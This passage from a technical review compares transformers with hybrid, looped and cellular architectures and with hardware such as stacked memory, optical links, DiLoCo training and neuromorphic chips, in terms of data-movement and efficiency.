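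Processing near memory would put small processors on separate dies next to the memory, giving two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Putting the processors on the memory die would give five to ten times, but Ma and Patterson consider that impractical for language models in data centres. The software would have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact, compared with 16 to 32 gigabytes for processors on a separate die. A local architecture, made of small parts that seldom exchange data, would fit such chips much better than a transformer does. It could use an energy saving that transformers have trouble reaching, if someone can build one that is equally capable.

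The third proposal is to stack memory and logic vertically. Putting the processor in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would keep the bandwidth the same and cut the power to between a half and a third, while custom stacks could also raise the bandwidth. Karfakis and colleagues simulated custom stacks on eight chips with the footprint of an A100, each limited to 250 watts. With the A100's own logic, stacked memory made decode 1.85 times as fast but training only 1.17 times as fast. These gains depend heavily on heat. With a limit of 200 watts, decode was 1.44 times as fast and training was slower than on an ordinary A100.

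The last remedy is faster delivery of small messages. Ma and Patterson suggest layouts with fewer hops, switches that add up partial results passing through them, and network connections closer to the arithmetic units. They also suggest that a chip could use an earlier result when a message is late, if the answers remain good enough.

Their diagnosis fits the energy figures, but arithmetic matters more than that diagnosis implies. Karfakis and colleagues modelled 144 A100s running DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, with a minimum speed required for each user. Doubling the memory bandwidth cut the energy per token by 26 per cent, and doubling the arithmetic speed cut it by 31 per cent. Faster arithmetic left time for larger batches, which spread the energy used to read weights over more users. Both savings depended on choosing a new batch size and a new way of dividing the work.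 With the old settings, no upgrade saved more than 6 per cent.

Patel and Singh agree that memory is the main constraint, and expect a mix of specialised chips rather than a single successor to the GPU. They also say that hardware drove a series of changes to attention. In the original design, every attention head stored its own keys and values. Later designs let heads share them, and DeepSeek's models store a compressed version. So the need to limit data movement has already changed how model builders design attention, but the resulting models are still transformers.

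In their roadmap, Chen and colleagues go further and call for machines with "dense local and sparse global connectivity". Most links would be short, and a few long optical links would let a message reach any part of the machine in a small number of hops. A transformer could run on this hardware, as ring attention shows. Chen and colleagues also recommend exploring Mamba and other designs that need less memory. But they report that deployed systems often run at only 5 to 20 per cent utilisation, so operators can still gain a lot from better software before they need a new architecture.

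### How far training can scale

Training uses each weight on many thousands of tokens between updates, so the time and energy needed to read it matter much less. The difficulty is keeping a very large number of chips supplied with data and synchronized. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) modelled a three-month training run and estimated that data movement would start to leave chips idle above about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, a hundred times the largest run at the time, and that the run would be infeasible above about 10³¹. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, published the same year by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the two limits at 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹.

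The higher limit is a "latency wall", which Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls a sort of "speed limit". A training step sends data forward through all the layers and back again, and each layer has to wait for the one before it. If a step takes at least two seconds, however many chips share the work, then 90 days allow at most 3.9 million steps. To train on more data in the same time, the builders have to process more of it in each step, but beyond some batch size the extra data teaches the model very little.

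It is too early to test this forecast. Epoch AI estimated that the computation in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, which would bring them to the lower limit around the end of 2027. The forecast also treats the H100 as current technology. The B200 has more than twice the H100's memory bandwidth, and Nvidia now links 72 GPUs in a group, up from 8. Training runs can therefore probably grow larger before limited bandwidth leaves chips idle, though more bandwidth does little about the latency wall.

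*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* lists several ways past the limits: larger batches, much faster networks, a tenfold cut in latency, and wider models with fewer layers. The last pushes architecture away from some designs that people expect wiring costs to favour. Looped transformers and ordinary nonlinear recurrent networks both add sequential work, which makes each training step longer.

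### Training across distant sites

Some of the data exchanged during training can be sent less often. In ordinary data-parallel training, several copies of a model each process part of a batch, and after every step they average their gradients, the numbers used to update the model's weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each copy has to send at least 14 gigabytes per step if each gradient takes 2 bytes. That is manageable within a data centre but very hard between distant ones.

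Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") in 2023. Each copy of the model trains alone for several hundred steps, then the copies average the total change in their weights and continue from the result. Doing this every 500 steps spreads the 14 gigabytes over those steps, which works out to 28 megabytes per step. In the original experiments, with models of up to 400 million parameters, eight copies matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

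Two papers from 2025 built on the method. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the links never have to carry all of it at once. It cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold for models with billions of parameters, at similar quality. A study of scaling laws for DiLoCo, which went up to 10 billion parameters, found that with careful tuning the method improved faster with model size than ordinary data-parallel training did. It also worked best with larger batches, which a builder needs to get past the latency wall. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, addresses resilience, a training run's ability to continue when parts of the system fail.

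The largest frontier models have about a trillion parameters, a hundred times more than the biggest model in the scaling study, so the bandwidth savings may not fully carry over. But DiLoCo changes only the timing of synchronisation between copies of the model, and each copy is still an ordinary transformer. A laboratory short of bandwidth between its sites can therefore try DiLoCo long before it considers a new architecture.

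### What each remedy relieves

Optical links mainly extend reach. They would help most with mixture-of-experts models, for which Bernadskiy and colleagues cite a measurement that communication took 47 per cent of forward-pass time, even on fast links. In their own simulation, models with over a trillion parameters train 2.7 times as fast when Lightmatter's optics join more chips into one group. They put their links' energy use at about 4.3 pJ per bit, roughly the same as copper. If products achieve that at a reasonable price, spreading experts across chips becomes much less of a problem, which weakens the best argument against today's transformers based on long wires.

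Optical links will need to offer more than lower energy per bit. Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, argue that packaging, heat and system-level robustness increasingly determine how well these links perform, and that ease of repair will help determine how widely data centres adopt them. In links made from arrays of tiny lasers, faster lanes need drivers that use more energy per bit, while using more, slower lanes requires each lane to be more reliable (*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives*, 2026).

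Linking more chips together lets a machine divide the weights and caches among them, and the chips read their shares in parallel. This raises the total bandwidth available for one user's reply, but the number of bytes to read and most of the energy used stay the same. The chips also have to combine their results in every layer, which again adds the latency of small messages.

Stacked memory improves the reads themselves, but only by a constant factor, perhaps two or three. A KV cache grows 32-fold when a text goes from 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Better memory therefore makes longer texts practical, but each new token still requires reading more data than the one before. Low-communication training does not affect inference, and within each site the copies of a model still need fast links.

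Even if all these remedies worked, two pressures on architecture would remain. Hardware would still have to read a separate cache for every user, which favours models that keep less of the past, either in a compressed cache or in a fixed-size state. Steps that must run in sequence would still add latency, which favours models with fewer of them. Linear recurrent layers do well on both counts, while nonlinear recurrent networks usually do well only on the first. A standard looped transformer does well on neither, so it gains little on today's hardware beyond having fewer weights to store. Cellular models would benefit from processors built into memory but would still carry information across the grid slowly.

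## Recurrent, hybrid and looped models compared with transformers at equal cost

Moving less data helps a model builder only if the model doesn't get worse. To test this, researchers train a transformer and a rival architecture with equal parameter counts, training text, arithmetic or training time. In such tests, hybrid models have matched or beaten transformers at sizes up to 48 billion parameters. Models with only linear recurrent layers have trouble recalling exact details from a text. Looped transformers perform better than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, but usually worse than ones that do the same amount of arithmetic.

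### Why linear recurrence trains in parallel

A linear recurrent layer can train on a whole text at once because two consecutive steps can be combined into a single step of the same form. When the state is a single number and each step is h_t = a_t·h_{t−1} + b_t, the steps (a_1, b_1) and (a_2, b_2) combine into (a_2·a_1, a_2·b_1 + b_2). The same rule joins these combined steps, in any grouping that keeps their order.

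Suppose a parallel scan runs on a text of eight tokens, with one processor for each. In the first round, every processor combines its own step with the one before it, covering two tokens. In the second, it combines that result with the one from two places back, covering four, and in the third it does the same with the result from four places back, covering eight. The number of tokens covered doubles each round, so a text of T tokens takes about log₂ T rounds, or 13 for 8,192 tokens.

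Older recurrent networks were nonlinear and had no such shortcut, so they needed 8,192 sequential steps for the same text. At each step the GPU multiplied a small state by a weight matrix and had to finish before starting the next, which left most of its arithmetic units idle.

Modern linear layers keep a matrix as their state, so combining two steps means multiplying matrices, which takes a lot of computation. Practical implementations therefore compromise between parallel and sequential processing. The hybrid model described in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, splits the text into chunks, processes the tokens within each chunk together, and passes the state from one chunk to the next in sequence. With chunks of 64 tokens, for example, 8,192 tokens take 128 sequential steps. That is more than the 13 a parallel scan would need,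 but each step has enough work to keep the GPU's matrix units busy.

### Memory for a text of a million tokens

A fixed-size state saves most when the text is long. Take a transformer with 64 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, each 128 numbers wide, at 2 bytes per number. For every token it stores a key and a value in each head of each layer:

64 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes = 256 KiB

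A text of 1,048,576 tokens therefore needs a 256 GiB cache. If only one layer in four keeps full attention, the cache shrinks to 64 GiB. The other 48 layers each add a small, fixed-size state. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a state of 1.05 MiB per layer for a 7-billion-parameter hybrid from the Allen Institute for AI. At that size, the 48 states take about 50 MiB, less than a thousandth of the 64 GiB cache.

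A B200 reads its memory at 8 terabytes per second. If it could hold the full cache, it would take about 34 milliseconds to read it for each new token, compared with about 9 milliseconds for the smaller cache. Zhang and colleagues report up to 75 per cent less cache and up to six times the decoding throughput at a million tokens. Throughput can rise by more than the cache shrinks because the freed memory leaves room for larger batches. Processing the prompt was 2.9 times as fast at a million tokens but about the same at 4,000 to 16,000, so short conversations gain little. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) likewise reports that linear layers begin to run faster at about 8,000 tokens.

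A hybrid's cache also still grows, at a quarter of the rate, so at four million tokens it is back to 256 GiB.

A transformer can save nearly as much memory without recurrence. Olmo 3, which Merrill and colleagues compared with their hybrid, uses sliding-window attention in three-quarters of its layers, where each token reads only the latest 4,096 tokens. Each of these layers needs 16 MiB however long the text becomes. In the 64-layer example, 48 of them would need 0.75 GiB, for a total of 64.75 GiB, compared with 64.05 GiB for the hybrid. At a million tokens, the choice between sliding-window and recurrent layers therefore hardly affects memory, and the case for recurrence depends on which kind of layer makes the better model.

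### What a fixed state forgets

Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Olmo Hybrid, keeps a matrix that maps keys to values. For each token, the layer looks up the token's key in the matrix, compares the result with the token's value, and writes a correction, while older entries fade.

A small example shows how this loses information. Suppose keys have two numbers, values have one, and nothing fades. After the layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), the state is (5, 7). The layer then has to store 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8). A lookup with that key returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6, which is 6.6 too high, so the layer subtracts 6.6 times the key and the state becomes (1.04, 1.72). The new key now returns 2, but the first key returns 1.04 instead of 5. At most d keys of width d can be at right angles to one another, so once d such keys are stored, adding another changes what at least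 one of them returns. Attention avoids this by storing every key and value separately.

In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues tested copying and Arora and colleagues tested recall, and recurrent models with a bounded state struggled with both. Newer layers have reduced the problem but not removed it. Merrill and colleagues trained small models to predict the results of short programs, and one task was to look up a single entry in a list of bits. The transformer was nearly perfect and the hybrid was perfect. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers got 83 per cent right with 64 bits and 68 per cent with 128, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Even a state of a few thousand numbers can easily hold 128 bits, so the cause is probably interference between keys rather than a shortage of space.

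Transformers have the opposite weakness. When models had to follow a series of updates to a variable, the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the series grew, while the recurrent model's stayed nearly perfect. Another task combined the two skills by having models follow updates to a pointer and then use it to look up a bit. Only the hybrid could do this reliably.

That success depended on a small change to the layer. In the usual Gated DeltaNet, an update can shrink what the state holds along a key but cannot reverse its sign. Merrill and colleagues doubled one coefficient to allow the reversal. Without this change, the hybrid's accuracy on the combined task fell to 57 per cent at the hardest setting. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and Kimi Linear do not use the change, so they may lack this advantage over transformers.

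*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) trained 72 models to find out how much attention a hybrid needs. The mix of layers made little difference to general language modelling, but recall improved as the share of full attention rose. The paper recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer. *Kimi Linear* reports a similar test at equal arithmetic, measuring perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. A pure transformer scored 5.77. Hybrids with three and seven linear layers per attention layer did better, at 5.65 and 5.70, but one with fifteen did worse, at 5.82.

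Most builders have stayed near that range. One Qwen3.5 model uses full attention in 15 of its 60 layers, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and Nvidia's Nemotron-H spaces its attention layers more widely and less regularly. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that hybrids had lower loss than a pure transformer at equal training compute, and that one attention layer in every eight layers worked well at high compute budgets.

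### Hybrids against transformers

| Comparison | Size | Training tokens | What stayed equal | Result for the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* | 340 million and 1.3 billion | 20 billion and 100 billion | Size and tokens | Similar language modelling; recall depends on the share of attention |
| *Kimi Linear* | 48 billion, 3 billion active per token | 1.4 trillion | Parameters, data and training recipe | Ahead on most tests |
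| Merrill and colleagues, main run | 7.0 billion against 6.8 billion | Up to 6 trillion | Most of the training set-up, and training speed | Same MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer tokens |
| Merrill and colleagues, scaling study | 60 million to 1 billion | 10 to 160 per parameter | Data, optimiser, number of layers and width | Lower loss for the same compute |

In *Kimi Linear*, the hybrid's lead over the transformer varied considerably between tests. It led by 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across subjects, and by 0.2 on grade-school maths problems, and it tied on a harder maths test. On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, the hybrid averaged 54.5 and the transformer 52.2, but the hybrid scored lower on two of the tests.

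The hybrid's lead on long texts also depends on removing the extra information about each token's position from its attention layers. Attention ordinarily needs this information, but Zhang and colleagues could remove it because the linear layers already process tokens in order. A version of the hybrid that kept it averaged 51.8, slightly below the transformer, so the linear layers alone did not produce the gain.

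Both of the models that Merrill and colleagues compared keep full attention in a quarter of their layers, so the test was of recurrent layers against sliding windows in the rest. Besides the saving on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, the hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens. The two models do about the same arithmetic per token, so these savings apply to computation as well. The hybrid scored lower on code at the end of pretraining, 17.1 to 19.6, and caught up in a later training stage. But that stage used different data and a different batch size from Olmo 3 7B's, so the pretraining results are the fairer comparison. On RULER, which tests how well a model uses long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 to Olmo 3's 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both used the same method of extending the context. At 4,000 tokens it scored lower, 92.8 to 95.8.

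The choice of linear layer also affects loss. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters in which replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Linear's layer, which lets each row of the state fade at its own rate, lowered loss by about 0.02. The curves that Merrill and colleagues fitted predict a loss gap of 0.04 between hybrid and transformer at 10²² operations. The data differ, but improvements within the hybrid family may lower loss by a good fraction of the amount that switching from transformer to hybrid does.

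### What looping saves

A looped transformer keeps full attention, so it has no fixed state to overload, but it also saves less. How much it saves depends on which transformer it is compared with. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, saves only weight storage compared with a transformer of 44 different layers. It stores as many weights as a transformer that runs 22 layers once, but does about twice the arithmetic and needs twice the cache. Raschka recounts that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

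*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Loopie-20B, a mixture-of-experts model that runs each layer twice in a row before going on to the next. That is the better order for keeping weights on the chip between passes, but each of its 27 layers has about 0.7 billion parameters, or 1.4 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, while a GPU's on-chip memory holds tens of megabytes. Even a single token, which uses only 8 of a layer's 128 experts, needs more than 100 megabytes of expert and attention weights, and the router may pick different experts on the second pass. On today's GPUs, a model like this would therefore have to read most of its weights twice. With many users in a batch, those reads are shared, so the extra reading per user is small.

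The stronger wiring argument for looping concerns training. When several copies of a model train together, the data they exchange grows with the number of stored parameters, while the arithmetic grows with the number of layers they run. A model that reuses its weights therefore does more arithmetic for each byte it sends. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, give this as one reason for building Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that looped its middle layers about 32 times on average in training. They trained it on 795 billion tokens using 4,096 AMD GPUs. Looping reduced the traffic, but the network still mattered. Each GPU reached 87 per cent of its achievable speed on a single machine but only 41 to 51 per cent in the full run, and the team had to write its own communication code to get round a problem with the interconnect.

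Huginn's answers improved with more loops, but the gains levelled off. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, its score rose from 28.0 per cent at the lowest of four loop settings to 38.2 per cent at the highest, and the last increase in loops added only half a percentage point. A 7-billion-parameter transformer from the Olmo family, trained on five times as many tokens, scored 57.4 per cent. With all its loops, Huginn does about as much arithmetic per token as a 50-billion-parameter model.

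### Looped models at equal cost

ByteDance's two looped Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run their layers four times and do well against larger transformers. Gao and colleagues object to that kind of comparison because training a 2.6-billion-parameter model with four loops takes about as much compute per token as training an ordinary 10.4-billion-parameter model. The looped model should therefore have to beat an ordinary model of that size.

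Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, tested looping on those terms. They trained 116 models, all of which applied 20 layers to each token. In the looped ones, a shared middle block ran two, four or eight times. Models of the same width thus did nearly the same arithmetic and needed about the same KV cache, and they differed in how many weights they stored. The researchers then fitted the loss L with the formula

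L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where D is the number of training tokens, N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_rec counts those in the loop, and r is the number of loops. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures what repetition is worth. If it were 1, running one block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If it were 0, the extra passes would add nothing.

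The measured φ was 0.46, which makes four passes worth about 1.9 blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. Looping twice raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.06, and looping eight times raised it by 0.09 to 0.12. In a check with 20 times the compute of the largest main runs, the loss of a model with four loops was still 0.06 higher.

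Better designs can raise the exponent φ. When Schwethelm and colleagues passed two parallel residual streams between loops instead of one, φ rose to 0.65, and models with two loops matched or beat the ordinary transformer at some budgets. They did not give the ordinary transformer the same improvement, so this comparison somewhat favours looping. The exponent fell to 0.38 when training sent the learning signal back through only the last few loops, a common way to reduce training compute that Huginn also used.

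Loopie seems to contradict these results. Gao and colleagues compared Loopie-20B, which uses 2 billion parameters per token, with an ordinary mixture-of-experts transformer that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Both trained on 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind for the first 600 billion and ahead after that. The looped model also did better in four smaller pairs, in which the ordinary model used between 0.15 billion and 1 billion parameters per token.

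The difference arises because Gao and colleagues matched the measured time per training step, not the arithmetic. By their estimate, Loopie did about 1.42 times as much work in that time. Training has to keep intermediate results for each stored layer, and Loopie stores 27 layers while the transformer stores 48. The memory this freed let each GPU process two sequences at a time instead of one, which used the hardware more efficiently. Loopie's advantage therefore comes from memory capacity during training and has little to do with memory bandwidth. It might shrink on chips with enough memory for the ordinary transformer to use larger batches too, although Gao and colleagues saw consistent efficiency gains on several kinds of GPU. They leave inference efficiency to future work. During inference, Loopie would ordinarily need 54 sets of keys and values, one for each layer application, while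 the transformer would need 48.

Loops beyond the second seem to add little. Gao and colleagues found the largest benefit at two loops, and Nanbeige's developers found that a third brought small gains but made training slower and less stable. More loops make sense when there is a hard limit on the number of stored parameters, as there might be on a phone. *Parcae* (2026) found that, for models fixed at 140 and 370 million parameters, the best way to use more compute was to increase loops and training data together.

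### From small studies to frontier models

The largest of these matched comparisons involve models that use 3 to 7 billion parameters per token. Moonshot's later flagship, Kimi K3, has 58 times as many total parameters as Kimi Linear and nearly the same share of attention layers, 24 out of 93, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). That shows Moonshot's confidence in the design, but K3 did not come with an equally large transformer for comparison. Moonshot said that K3 trained about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but this figure also includes the effect of sparser experts, better data and a new way of connecting layers, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. There is even less evidence on looping in frontier models. A press report said that GPT-6 Astra uses it, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

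Rankings can also reverse as models grow or train longer. Raschka points to Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design that loops some tokens more often than others. At 135 million parameters the ordinary transformer was better, but at larger sizes the looped design caught up and often beat it. In a 6-billion-parameter version of Loopie, running each layer twice in a row was worse than repeating the whole stack for about the first 1.2 trillion training tokens, and better afterwards. The longest runs by Schwethelm and colleagues used 47 billion tokens, so their exponent might not hold for models that train on hundreds of times as much text.

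Researchers estimate how larger models will perform by fitting curves to small ones and extending them. Merrill and colleagues project that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. Their curves predicted the loss of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3 per cent, which is impressive for a fit to models of up to 1 billion. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the error was 1.7 per cent. That is almost as large as the predicted gap between the architectures at 10²² operations, which is about 1.8 per cent of the loss and has a 95 per cent confidence interval that includes zero. The direct result at 7 billion parameters is good evidence for hybrids, but the claim that their advantage grows with size is much less certain.

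The transformers these models compete with are changing too. In November 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which keeps K3's 69 linear layers but makes the 24 attention layers sparse. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, a learned selector now picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for the model to attend to when it processes each new token, whereas K3 attended to all of them. A pure transformer could use the same method. It would still store a full cache in every layer, but at a million tokens each layer would read only about one stored token in 500, plus whatever the selector needs. Hybrids that beat full attention today would then have to beat transformers that move far less data than the ones in these studies.

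## Cellular models and chips built around short connections

None of the recurrent, hybrid and looped models compared so far is local in space. Only cellular models could have short wires, and all of them are still prototypes. A prototype can show that a design can be built and trained, but not that it would beat a transformer a thousand times larger, because rankings between architectures sometimes reverse as models grow.

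### How a neural cellular automaton works

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, use an automaton small enough to follow in full. It is a grid of 12 by 12 cells that wraps round at the edges, and each cell holds one of ten symbols. One update goes as follows:

1. Each cell reads its own symbol and those of its eight neighbours.
2. It feeds the nine symbols into a small network with about 600 weights, the same network for every cell.
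3. The network scores each of the ten symbols, and the cell nearly always takes the one with the highest score.
4. All the cells change together, and the next update begins.

A change can spread only one cell per update, so it needs 999 updates to cross a grid 1,000 cells wide if the edges don't wrap around. A million-token text would fill a square grid of that width, with one token per cell. By comparison, Kimi K3 passes each token through 93 layers, and a single attention layer can fetch information from anywhere earlier in the text.

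A thousand updates need not be slow on a suitable chip. If each took 100 nanoseconds, information would cross the grid in a tenth of a millisecond. Training is harder because the usual method stores every cell's state at every update to work out how each weight affected the result. For a single text, storing 1,000 updates of a million cells with 16 two-byte numbers each takes 32 gigabytes. With 4,096 numbers per cell, the width of the vectors in Llama 2 7B, it takes about 8 terabytes. Recomputing some states saves memory but adds computation. Designers could also add a few long links or a second, coarser grid, but the model would then no longer be purely local.

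### Automata as a source of training data

Published automata are still very small. In 2025, Google researchers introduced differentiable logic automata, which replace the shared network with a trainable circuit of logic gates. Their demonstrations included small pixel patterns and the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a classic cellular automaton.

Automata have come closest to language models as a source of training data. For each training sequence, Lee and colleagues drew a new random rule and a random starting grid, ran the automaton, and cut every grid into 36 patches that served as tokens. A transformer learned to predict the next patch, which required it to infer the rule from the grids so far. It trained on 164 million of these tokens before moving to ordinary text. In models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters, this preparatory stage typically lowered the final perplexity by 4 to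 6 per cent and made training up to 1.6 times as fast. It even worked better than a preparatory stage with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The gain from automaton data may come largely from a weak baseline. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4 per cent improvement with the original settings. When they gave the token vectors much smaller random starting values, both models improved, but the text-only model improved more, and the gap closed. At equal total compute, automaton data never gave a lower loss on text than training on text alone, in tests of up to 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens. It did help when added to a fixed budget of 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but that advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens.

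Lee and colleagues trained their largest model on 98 billion tokens, more than Stern and colleagues tested, so a benefit at larger sizes remains possible. But such a benefit would not be evidence for local architectures, because the model that learns from the automata is an ordinary transformer. Most of the benefit Lee and colleagues found came through the attention layers, which have the longest reach of any part of the model.

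### Dragon Hatchling

The company Pathway has made a more direct attempt at a language model built from local parts. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of artificial neurons in which each neuron exchanges signals only with those it is wired to. The model stores its memory of the text in the connections, which strengthen when activity in one neuron follows activity in another. "Local" here refers to the wiring diagram, not physical distance, since a wire may join neurons at opposite ends of a chip.

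The trained version has no such wires. Each neuron computes a message, typically of 256 numbers. The machine adds up the messages from all the neurons and sends every neuron the same total. A model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons. On a square mesh with about 181 neurons to a side, collecting the total and sending it back would take roughly 360 steps, and this happens several times in every layer.

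Kosowski and colleagues made this change to suit existing hardware. GPUs are good at such sums, and training this version was between 100 and 100,000 times as cost-effective as training versions that they could run only on ordinary processors. The cost of computing on today's machines therefore led them to move a design that began as local towards global communication.

In this form, Dragon Hatchling performed about as well on language and translation as GPT-2-type transformers trained on the same data, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. On translation, the version that matched the transformer at every size had extra gating. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest frontier models have about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest Dragon Hatchling tested. The results show that the broadcast design can be trained and works at small sizes, but they can't show whether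 a model with real neuron-to-neuron wires would do as well.

The trained model is both recurrent and looped, as defined earlier. Its state has a fixed size, but with ten layers it contains more than three times as many numbers as the weights, and each user needs a separate state. Only about 5 per cent of the neurons are active for a typical token, so a chip that could skip the rest would move much less data.

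*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor model with 150 million parameters on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The model solved 29.5 per cent of the 400 public tasks, with two attempts at each, for $0.0007 per task. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, at its low setting, scored 34.2 per cent at about 11 times the cost, after a price cut in July 2026. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller model, because Engdahl and colleagues trained it on puzzles of this kind, while Luna is a general language model, and because they compared their own hardware costs with OpenAI's prices.

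The model extended lines and copied shapes perfectly at every size tested, and it could usually sort up to five bars by height. With eight bars, it got only 1 of 24 answers right. When the demonstrations included an eight-bar example, it got 13 of 24 right on a matching test. Sorting requires comparing objects across the whole grid, so one might expect a local model to show this pattern. But Pathway keeps the model's dimensions and exact update rules secret, so outsiders can't tell how local it is.

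Pathway also reports 97.4 per cent on Sudoku Extreme, a set of hard puzzles. Three leading language models from early 2025, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored close to zero on it. *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles* describes another tiny network, the Tiny Recursive Model, which solves Sudokus well by repeatedly refining its answer. Repeated refinement is therefore a more likely explanation for Pathway's score than anything specific to Dragon Hatchling's wiring.

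In August 2026, Pathway (2026) said that early experiments had confirmed transformer-like scaling from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters. If that holds up, the design would be near frontier size. The announcement gives no losses or baselines for those runs, and the company still describes a large language model of this type as a plan.

### What chips with short connections run

The hardware is much further along than the models. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory beside each artificial neuron and using energy mainly when a neuron sends a brief signal called a spike. Intel's Loihi 2 has up to a million neurons per chip, and its Hala Point system joins 1,152 of these chips. Patel and Singh describe SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with 46 million or 216 million parameters. It is built on RWKV, a recurrent design with linear attention, and its developers reported that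 it used about a fifth of the energy on suitable hardware. Patel and Singh conclude that no current neuromorphic chip can run a frontier-scale language model.

Many reported energy savings from spiking also leave out most of the energy used. In *Matterhorn*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) modelled four spiking transformers on a commercial 22-nanometre process and found that additions used only 1.4 to 2.6 per cent of the energy. Moving spikes and reading weights used most of the rest. A spike takes more energy to send than a number in a regular stream because it must carry an address. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that spiking saves energy only if a neuron sends fewer than about 0.35 spikes for each value it represents. Three of the four designs sent between 1.3 and 4 spikes per value.

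Yan and colleagues' own design encodes a value in the timing of a single spike and sends nothing for the most common values, which cuts the average to 0.26 spikes per value. Its estimated energy use is 33 per cent lower than that of the ordinary 4-bit network they converted it from. This is a much smaller saving than the 13- and 27-fold savings that earlier papers had calculated from arithmetic alone. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are still transformers after conversion.

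IBM's NorthPole chip keeps memory and arithmetic together without using spikes. Patel and Singh credit it with up to five times the energy efficiency of an H100, but that figure is for image recognition, not language.

Other chips compute inside the memory. Samsung's version has 4.92 terabytes per second of bandwidth inside the memory, four times the bandwidth of the chip's external connections. Research designs often give such memory only part of the work. One design, AttAcc, leaves the feed-forward layers on a GPU and moves attention, the transformer's most global operation, into the memory, which has the shortest connections and already holds each user's KV cache. For a model with 175 billion parameters, this made the system up to 2.81 times as fast as a conventional one with the same memory capacity.

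Groq and Cerebras keep a model's weights on the chip instead of in external memory. A Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs hundreds of chips. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. The figures below come from Patel and Singh, except for the Cerebras comparison, which comes from *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

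| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Compared with a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix AiMX, computing inside memory | OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | About 330 for one user | No GPU figure |
| Samsung-type memory with processors, on an Alveo U280 board | GPT, 1.3 billion | About 348 | 1.6 times an A100, for the memory-limited part of the work |
| Groq, about 576 chips | Llama, 70 billion | About 300 per user | About 10 times an H100 |
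| Cerebras WSE-3 | gpt-oss, 120 billion | 2,940 | 65 times an H100 |

The H100 speed used to calculate the last row, 45 tokens per second, looks far too low. Based on the dimensions Liu and colleagues give, gpt-oss uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token. An H100's memory could supply those weights about 670 times a second for a single user, even at one byte per weight, which is twice the size they assume. Serving many users together would raise the total further.

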